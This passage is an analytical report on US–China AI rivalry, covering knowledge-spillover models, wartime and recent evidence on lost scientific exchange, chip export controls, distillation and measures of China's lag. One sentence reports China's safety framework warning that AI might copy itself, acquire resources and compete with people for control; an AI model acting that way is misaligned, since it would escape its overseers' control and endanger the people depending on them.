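The firms in the model can also spend more when they lose access to each other's findings, but Chinese laboratories can't always do this because they are short of chips. If each firm's effort stayed at 1.75 while the spillover fell from 0.8 to 0.2, progress would fall by a third, from 3.16 to 2.11. In the model, money can also replace any missing finding. But if a discovery depends on a rare insight, a laboratory that never hears of that insight may spend heavily and still not make the discovery.

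In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the two firms are identical and knowledge leaks equally in both directions. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000) extended the model to firms of different sizes, which fits the two countries better, in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*. But the original model measures progress by how far costs fall, not by when a new capability arrives, and it doesn't allow for research causing an accident. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin warned that they had ignored many crucial aspects of research.

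### If everyone published everything

Exchange may not always speed research, because sharing can take away the motive to work. In the bottom row of the table, where everything leaks, each firm makes half the effort it would make if nothing leaked, and progress is no faster. For the same reason, the racing laboratories in Gan's model slow to the pace of a common limit if they all publish everything at once.

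Gan's result leaves out the main reason to expect exchange to speed up research. In the model, laboratories that share everything advance at a pace set by the average of their research, not the total. Three laboratories that publish everything move no faster than one laboratory working alone at the same rate, and gain nothing from avoiding duplicated work. Gan shows that full publication would remove much of the motive to hurry, but not that it would slow research once laboratories could also build on one another's findings. The spillover model includes both effects, which cancel out when everything leaks. Progress in that model is fastest when only some findings leak, because firms learn from each other and still have a reason to try.

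Exchange is only partial in practice, because laboratories release findings late and keep some private. If rivals learn of a laboratory's findings six months late, it can keep a lead of up to six months. In Gan's model, a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises the chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent. The model leaves out that published findings also reach foreign laboratories that may publish nothing in return. When rivalry reduces today's exchange, it therefore removes only a weak restraint on the race.

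### A follower that learns from a leader

American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones, so the two sides have different amounts to learn from each other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a country that follows a leader, as part of a study of how long a verified pause could last. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

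The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent. The follower therefore gains less from diffusion as the gap narrows, and nothing once it has caught up.

Diffusion initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress, so halving diffusion would at first cut the follower's speed by about 41 percent and leave the leader's speed unchanged. The long-run effect is smaller, because a slower follower has a wider gap left to learn from and its own research keeps accelerating. If the leader stopped work altogether, halving diffusion would increase the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9.

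Gan's 81 percent is an inference, not a measurement. It rests on two judgements by the AI Futures Project, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. A follower that did all its own research at a steady pace would make up a six-month lag in six months. If it needs twice as long, most of its progress must come from learning from the leader, which slows as the gap closes. In a simpler version of the calculation with steady speeds, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. Across that range, halving diffusion would cut the follower's initial speed by 29 to 47 percent.

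The equation doesn't show whether lost exchange slows the frontier, because Gan assumes that the leader learns nothing from the follower. Meta's attempt to work out DeepSeek's methods suggests that some knowledge does flow back. If a tenth of American progress came from Chinese findings, for example, halving that flow would slow the frontier by about 5 percent at first. That slowdown is small compared with the follower's loss, but unlike that loss, it affects when the most capable systems arrive.

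People also move to the leading country. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third of the foreign students on visas in American doctoral programmes in science and engineering come from China. A barrier meant to stop findings from leaving the United States can also keep out Chinese researchers.

### Science during the First World War

The strongest evidence that lost exchange damages research comes from the First World War, which in 1914 split scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues as punishment. German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in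 physics and chemistry before the war, and British scientists had won 20 percent, so each camp lost touch with some of the best research in the world.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers from 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930. After 1914 the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent. Scientists probably didn't know about the new enemy papers. They went on citing enemy papers from before the war about as much as other prewar work, which suggests they weren't refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism.

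Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from abroad with those in fields that had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work much more than American biologists had. The results imply that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had lost access to foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

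A small amount of research accounted for much of the loss. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. The scientists best able to make up for the loss therefore suffered most from it, which suggests that extra effort cannot replace every missing finding.

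War disrupts science in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues accounted for the obvious ones. They allowed for changes that affected a whole camp or field in a given year. They also checked obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers. The results held when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work.

The 30 percent figure is a difference between two groups, not the overall slowdown in science. If universities moved money and students from biochemistry to biology, biology may have gained some of what biochemistry lost. Access is also much easier today, when a Chinese engineer can read an American paper the day it appears online. Iaria and colleagues note that the main difficulty now is finding the important papers among millions. The wartime evidence applies best to research that laboratories don't publish, because foreigners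 have no paper to read.

### American science under suspicion

Recent tension between the United States and China has been a milder test of how lost exchange affects research. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, wrote to universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the known investigations involved 214 scientists, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned money or activities in China. The Justice Department ran a parallel programme, the China Initiative, from 2018 to 2022.

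In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014. They compared this group with 78,086 who had written papers with foreign colleagues but none in China. After 2018, the first group published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers relative to the second, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent. The declines were no larger at universities with publicly known investigations, so fear of investigation evidently spread far beyond the people being investigated.

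Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the decline. Several had lost access to students, laboratories or equipment in China, and two had lost their NIH funding for years. Others stopped working with Chinese colleagues, though it was still legal, because they thought a mistake in the paperwork was too dangerous. The scientists with ties to China did not make up for the lost collaboration by working more with other countries.

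The drop in citations is harder to interpret than the drop in papers, because other scientists may have avoided citing people under suspicion, and Jia and colleagues can't separate this from a fall in quality. The two groups also already differed greatly between 2015 and 2018, when scientists with ties to China averaged 384 citations for each year's papers, compared with 114 for the other group. Jia and colleagues therefore compare how each group changed over time, and the results hold when they weight the groups to make them more alike. The decline also began in 2019, before the pandemic.

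Some scientists changed research topics instead of giving up. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked only with colleagues from other countries. After tensions between the U.S. and China began, those with ties to China received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others. Their papers also moved further from their earlier topics, often before they had won any new grant, so new funding doesn't fully explain the change.

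Scientists who changed topic generally lost less funding, but in sensitive fields such as digital hardware and nanotechnology, they lost even more. Those who changed topic also received fewer citations, as one would expect when experts move into fields they know less well. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with ties to China were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the comparison group. Political tension redirected these scientists' research, and the change probably slowed them down.

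The effect on students began earlier. Flynn and colleagues used the online CVs of about 129,000 doctoral students and found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American programmes after 2016. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Those who did study in the United States became 4 percent less likely to stay. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers already working there fell by 8 to 11 percent. The decline began before the main policies took effect and extended to people with no professional ties to China, so Flynn and colleagues attribute it mostly to a hostile atmosphere. Glennon, a co-author of the study, told R&D World that losing a collaborator permanently harms a researcher's productivity.

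The studies disagree about whether China lost too. Jia and colleagues found that the fields the investigations hit hardest grew more slowly in both countries than in 48 others, and the association was stronger for China. But they call this comparison preliminary, and something else may have slowed those fields. Flynn and colleagues found that individual Chinese researchers who had relied on American science cited American work less after 2016, especially recent work, but their output hardly fell. They could still read American papers, whereas scientists in 1914 often could not read papers from the enemy camp.

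If Flynn and colleagues are right, most of the damage fell on the United States, the country that raised the barriers. Gan's follower equation would predict the opposite, because it describes findings that flow from leader to follower. The American losses came mainly from frightened researchers and missing students, and these are the losses that could slow research at the frontier.

### How much delay?

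A drop in citations to medical papers can't be converted directly into a slowdown in AI, but it gives a rough sense of scale. In Jia's study, the scientists with ties to China earned about 60 percent of the two groups' combined citations. They lost about 8 percent of their citations, by an estimate that gives more weight to heavily cited scientists, which is about 5 percent of the combined total.

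In Gan's model of racing laboratories, a 5 percent loss of research output would delay the finish from 18 months to about 18.6. A 30 percent loss, as large as the relative loss among wartime biochemists, would delay it to about 22. Because research output in the model rises with the square root of computing power, a laboratory would need about 11 percent more computing power to make up for the 5 percent loss, and about double its computing power to make up for the 30 percent loss.

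AI companies are adding computing power so quickly that the smaller loss would hardly matter. The larger loss would, but only if American laboratories relied on Chinese research as much as American biochemists once relied on foreign research. Showing that lost exchange outweighs added effort would therefore require evidence of how much each country's AI laboratories learn from the other's.

### Exchange in AI research

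American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than they did in 2000, but far fewer than expected from how much each country collaborates overall. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each pair of countries, they compared the number of joint papers and citations with the number expected if countries with the same collaboration totals chose partners at random.

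In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But the French papers made up nearly 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations and only about 5 percent of Italy's, so the tie with Tunisia was closer than it looks from the raw counts. By this measure, ties between the United States and China have weakened since the 2000s, in both joint papers and citations. From 2017 to 2021 the United States had unusually close ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other.

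Rivalry can't explain all of this, because the gap began to widen well before relations soured. Gallo and colleagues also found that most of the top producers of AI research were moving apart, including the large members of the European Union, which are not hostile to one another. A large country may need foreign partners less as its own research community grows. Findings can still travel between the United States and China through third countries. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel all grew closer to both.

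Patent citations suggest that the United States and China still learn a great deal from each other, though China learns more. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents in both countries, then traced which earlier patents they cited. Citations between the two countries have increased over time. Chinese patents rely heavily on American technology, while American patents rely much less on Chinese technology. This supports Gan's picture of a follower that learns from a leader, and it implies that cutting off this exchange would slow China more than it would slow research at the frontier.

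But patents don't cover methods that companies keep secret or release without patenting, and they may understate what Americans now learn from China. According to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, China overtook the United States around 2020 as the largest producer of scientific articles and now publishes almost twice as many. The institute is a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy. Article counts don't measure quality, but American researchers who stop reading Chinese work now miss much more research than they would have twenty years ago.

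Joint papers are a more direct test of whether collaboration improves AI research. In *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (2024), Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues compared papers written by authors from both countries with similar papers that each country produced without the other, and found that the joint papers had more impact.

That doesn't prove that collaboration made them better. Good researchers find it easier to attract foreign partners, and they may reserve the extra trouble of working across the Pacific for their most promising projects. Matching can account for differences that appear in the data, such as past citations, but not for the quality of an idea before anyone has worked on it. Colleagues in both countries are also ready to cite a joint paper. The scientists with ties to China in Jia's study earned more than three times as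 many citations as the comparison group even before the investigations, which shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. A stronger test would follow the same AI researchers before and after they lost their foreign partners, as Jia and colleagues did for the life sciences.

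## What chip controls and closed access have changed

American chip controls are the most deliberate attempt by either the United States or China to slow the other's AI research. After four years, they should have affected both the speed and shape of progress, but the effects are hard to isolate because Chinese companies have found ways around the controls and Washington has kept changing them.

### Four years of restrictions

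After the Biden administration's first chip controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the administration restricted those too. In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed the rules somewhat. It began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips case by case, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The seller has to show that American buyers will still have enough chips. The Chinese customer has to adopt procedures that support the export rules and make the chips available for independent testing in the United States.

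China then imposed its own restrictions on buying American chips. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Beijing required companies to get approval before buying H200s. In spring 2026, remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that China had not bought any. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites Reuters' sources as saying that Chinese regulators have also told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market.

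Restrictions on access to models came later. In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank. In June foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's strongest models. Alberto notes in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* that the US government thought Anthropic's Mythos dangerous enough to withdraw from allies as well.

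In October the US government removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, which restricts officials' use of it without limiting Chinese AI development. Many Chinese laboratories had rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and by November the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The tighter rules probably hurt Chinese laboratories more than the removal of DeepSeek did.

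### Measuring the Chinese lag

The usual measure of how far China is behind is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates this with an index that combines results from many tests into one score. American companies have built every model at the frontier of that index since 2023.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes a similar comparison for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compares each one with the first publicly available closed model that had an equal or higher score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it was 93 days.

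Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a fair proxy for China's. The lag varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models behind best American ones (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
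| Best open-weight models behind best closed ones (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind best public closed models (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| GLM-5.3 behind best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train their models on public questions or very similar ones, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

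Estimates of how far China was behind differed for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. When it launched in July 2026, Alberto declared that China was now "zero months" behind. Zvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3* and suspected that the model did better on tests than in practical use. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that British government testers later found its cyber skills far behind the frontier.

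The measured lag also depends on how it is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, the one below it, or a smooth trend line. Raschka uses the model above, which tends to understate the lag because American laboratories may have passed the Chinese score in private months before they released a model.

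The best-known figure for the gap between American and Chinese models is misleading. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent and concluded that it had "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores for March 2026 as 1,503 points for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. A difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Expressing that difference as a percentage of the score is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, though people's preferences would be the same.

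Tests that are easy for every model can also hide a gap between them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, scored models on four tests from the early days of chatbots. It found that by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released a newer model, o1, by then.

### How long would the lag be without controls?

The chip controls may be working even if China is only months behind, a lag that critics often cite against them. A three-month lag could be due entirely to the controls, if Chinese laboratories would have drawn level without them, or not at all, if they would have been three months behind anyway. The lag could even shrink while the controls work, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

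A lag behind the frontier doesn't show that chip controls succeeded. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December 2026 and was 175 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, even though Amazon can buy any chip on the market.

Computing power is a better place to look for the effect of the controls. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the American advantage in computing power for training models at about 16 to 1.

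Chinese chips don't come close to filling the gap left by chip controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres and found that it had about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

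China therefore still relies on American technology. ServerNews reports that IFP estimates the computing power available to China, including imports, smuggled chips and rentals abroad, as equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65 percent coming from American-designed chips. Rentals would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, so the November rules put a large part of the forecast in doubt.

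Chinese laboratories have fewer chips partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to a Brookings comparison of the two countries' AI strategies. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected infrastructure spending in 2026 of $764 billion by the five largest American cloud companies and $102 billion by four large Chinese companies. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Caixin Global (2026). This ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the Chinese government's investment in AI.

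These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lag comes from controls. IFP calculates that a 16-to-1 advantage in training should put the United States about 13 months ahead, and that China closes half of that gap by learning from American models. Sixteen to one is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If China's share of chips matched its share of spending, the advantage would be about 7.5 to 1, or about one doubling less. By this estimate, the controls account for between three and four of the 13 months, and for a little under two of the six and a half months that remain after China's learning from American models.

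That guess is probably low, because Chinese companies would have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. It also assumes that every doubling of computing power moves a country ahead by the same number of months. Still, it explains how controls could matter and leave China close behind. A country that loses half its computing power falls behind by only a few months, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

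Qian finds that none of China's other advantages is enough to make up for its missing chips. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries, and of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the power is of little use without chips. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest, but Heffernan's estimate that Huawei's recent chips can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026 better supports Qian's view.

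### Learning from American models

Chinese laboratories can partly make up for missing chips by *distillation*. This means prompting one AI model to produce text and then training another model on that text, as Toner (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Distillation is the main channel for the diffusion in Gan's model, in which a follower learns from a leader.

Distillation saves computing power because the follower's model learns from discoveries the leader has already made. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares a distilled model to a student with a tutor. DeepSeek trained one of its small models on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful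 model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag behind the United States could almost double without distillation, or training on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all. That estimate covers every benefit of following, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Blocking distillation alone would still leave Chinese engineers able to adopt methods that American laboratories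 have proved to work, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, read researchers' blogs and hear gossip from San Francisco.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the regularity of the lag shows that Chinese laboratories are copying American models. If they copy each model and release the result a few months later, they will always be a few months behind. But two countries whose resources grow at about the same rate would also stay about the same distance apart, even if neither copied the other. Heffernan reports that some analysts estimate the big Chinese cloud companies are increasing their investment by more than 80 percent a year and the American ones by about 76 percent. Zvi thinks Moonshot did distil Claude, but that distillation doesn't come close to fully explaining Kimi K3. The model's score was about what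 earlier Chinese progress would have predicted.

American companies have responded by closing their models further. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to hide their models' reasoning from customers who exploited a flaw to read it, and Anthropic now charges for some requests that its model refuses to answer, which makes failed attempts at distillation expensive. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though the reduction may not last. The measures may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

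American companies have closed off distillation, which will test how much China depends on their models. If Khan is right, new Chinese models should soon fall further behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, and Reuters has reported that Zhipu delayed releases because it could not get enough chips. The effects of losing distillation and losing chips will be hard to separate, because Washington restricted chip rentals in the same months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to show either effect.

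Closed access keeps foreigners from using a model as well as from learning from it. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a study of 13 large American companies to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos in April 2026 to look for flaws in their software. From a base of 29 flaws per company each month, their disclosures rose by about 36 relative to those of 267 Chinese technology companies that could not use the model. Relative to 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been about to find more flaws anyway. But if even the smaller figure is right, a country without the best models repairs its software more slowly.

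### Research under political risk

*Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models how companies react when they fear losing foreign supplies. Each company can import an input or use a domestic substitute, and it can pay for research that makes the substitute more productive. As politics abroad becomes more likely to make the import more expensive, more companies pay for the research, and they then import less even if the price never rises. The companies that depend most on imports do no research, because they are too far from being able to manage without them.

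Flynn, Levy and colleagues tested this with American patents and a long-running index of political risk in each country. They counted an industry as more exposed if it had earlier bought a larger share of its imports from countries that later became risky. Patents rose in industries after their exposure increased, and had not been rising faster in those industries beforehand. Private companies accounted for most of the increase, which was no larger in government-funded technologies.

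The results for rivals are the most relevant to AI. In data from many countries, political trouble in a non-ally raised innovation much more than trouble in an ally, which often had no detectable effect. Governments are also more likely to restrict trade when a non-ally becomes unstable. Almost all of the increase in innovation came from countries that already did a lot of research, as China does.

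This is good evidence that rivalry redirects research, but it doesn't show that rivalry increases the total amount of research. Flynn, Levy and colleagues compare industries that face more risk with industries that face less, so they would find the same result whether engineers moved from one to the other or worked harder. A patent for a replacement also doesn't show that the replacement is any good.

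### Which changes would have happened anyway?

The clearest change in China is the shift toward domestic chips. The Chinese government wanted these long before 2022, and its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for the chip industry in 2015. But Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior local products while they could get the best foreign ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024) that the controls changed this by pushing Chinese chipmakers to work with domestic suppliers they had previously passed over. DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

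The controls have therefore probably sped up an existing policy, but they have also made it harder to carry out. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines. CNAS, cited by Heffernan, estimates that only about 26 percent of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need.

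The evidence that controls made Chinese training methods more efficient is weaker. A laboratory with few chips has a reason to use them efficiently. Moonshot says that the design of Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as the previous version did. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, the model consists of 896 specialised networks but uses only 16 of them for any request.

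However, American and European laboratories had used this kind of design before, and every company saves money by training models more efficiently. ChinaTalk lists American efficiency gains among the things that Chinese laboratories copy. Scarcity has probably made Chinese engineers look harder for savings, but it hasn't made them build small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and Zvi attributes many of its gains to its size.

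Chinese companies' decisions to release downloadable weights have even less to do with the chip controls. Meta led in open-weight models until DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 encouraged other Chinese companies to release theirs, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Graylin attributes the practice to commercial motives. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. ByteDance, which has a very popular chatbot, faces the same chip controls but keeps its main model closed.

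Chip controls may have made releasing models openly more attractive to Chinese companies. A company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can let them run the model on their own computers. It gains users this way but can't easily charge them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

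The controls also seem unlikely to explain China's emphasis on putting AI to wide use. By Graylin's figures, China accounts for more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and a country with that many factories would want AI in them whatever chips it could buy. Chinese laboratories are still trying to build frontier models too, as Moonshot did with the largest open-weight model in the world.

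### The case for controls and the case against

In *2028*, Anthropic argues for chip controls by describing two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States tightens its controls and stops distillation, and democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, it does neither, and China is close behind. According to the paper, American action now might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic profits from a policy that holds back its competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. The United States has a larger advantage in chips than in any other resource, and China can't quickly replace them. Somala and Bye expect the controls to keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia by 2030.

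Supporters also argue that if four years of controls haven't worked, it is because they were only partial. Chinese companies bought chips before each new rule took effect, smuggled others and rented more abroad. CNAS adds that delay could be harmful now, because AI is beginning to help develop better AI, so each American model that Chinese laboratories distil may help them build their own next model faster.

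Graylin, who worked in China's technology industry for decades, argues against the controls. Graylin estimates that China's lag shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States tightened its controls. Chinese companies learned to do more with fewer chips, and their suppliers gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. As China needs American technology less, Washington loses leverage in future negotiations. American chip companies and their allies also lose sales. Graylin would keep narrow controls on military uses and weapons of mass destruction.

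Graylin concedes that the controls hurt Chinese chipmakers in the near term, that their products are still one or two generations behind, and that controls might gain valuable time in a war. The argument from the shrinking lag is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how much the lag would have shrunk without controls. The argument about lost leverage is stronger. When Washington offered to license the H200, Beijing made the chip harder to buy, which a country desperate for American chips would be unlikely to do. This fits the model by Flynn, Levy and colleagues, in which a country that threatens to cut off supplies loses customers even if it doesn't carry out the threat.

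Much of the disagreement over chip controls is about timing. Controls hurt China most early on, while it lacks good chips of its own, and hurt the United States most later, if China learns to make them. People who expect the decisive advances in AI before 2030 have reason to want controls, because Huawei will probably still be behind. Those who expect the competition to last for decades have more reason to worry about creating a rival chip industry.

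### Have controls slowed the frontier?

Chip controls may have sped up the American companies that set the pace at the frontier. If manufacturers can make only a limited number of advanced chips, those that China can't buy are available to other buyers. The American rule that H200 exports must not leave American buyers short is based on the same reasoning.

Suppose that without controls China would have received 20 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 instead of 10, and the United States 62 percent instead of 72. The controls would then have given American companies 16 percent more computing power. In Gan's model that would raise their research output by about 8 percent. The true figure could be much smaller, because without controls chipmakers might have built more factories to supply Chinese customers.

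But chip controls and closed access also reduce sales. Nvidia has less money for research without its Chinese customers, and Anthropic has less without the fees from those who distilled its models. American cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so neither loss is likely to slow progress at the frontier much.

A larger loss would come if Chinese laboratories stopped sharing their methods. So far they have kept sharing, and American companies have benefited. Graylin recalls that Cursor, an American company, presented a coding model as its own after building it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Western laboratories can legally train on the output of Chinese open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the same use of their own models. Skills that a Chinese laboratory distilled from Claude can therefore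 return to the United States in a Chinese model.

That exchange could end even if no government stops it. Alibaba has kept the largest model in its Qwen 3 series closed, and Graylin says the company's managers are debating whether to keep giving models away or protect their revenue.

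## Why each side knows too little about the other

Engineers who work with colleagues from a rival country learn how those colleagues train their models, what they hope to build, and what worries them. Governments that cut such exchanges therefore lose some knowledge of the rival as well as some research.

A government needs to know four things about a rival in AI. The rival's *capabilities* are what it can do now, including with models it hasn't released. Its *aims* are what it wants from AI, which might be AGI, better factories or military superiority. Its *safety practice* is what its laboratories do to test and control their models. The fourth is the rival's *beliefs about one's own side*, such as whether Washington would ever agree to slow down.

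Capabilities are the easiest to study, because analysts can measure data centres from satellite images and test a Chinese model as soon as its weights are released. Safety practice is harder to study. Since 2024 China's internet regulator has warned in its safety framework that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*, but the framework doesn't show how carefully laboratories test their models. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of interviews, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that Chinese laboratories expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. If so, they may do less safety research of their own than the official warnings suggest.

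In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments each apparently thought that slowing AI development would help the other. That month Amodei, who wants slower development, also called for continued chip controls and other measures to slow China. Two days later a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival, as Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports. On the same day Trump wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres.

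Spying reveals more about a rival's capabilities than its intentions. A spy can steal a model's weights or a list of chip orders, but a government that hasn't yet decided what it wants from AI has no secret plan to steal. Spies who get caught also make the rival more suspicious. Understanding a rival is also different from trusting it, which means expecting it to keep its word. Learning that a rival plans to cheat would rightly reduce trust.

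### When understanding changes the choice

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one country gets from each combination.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3.

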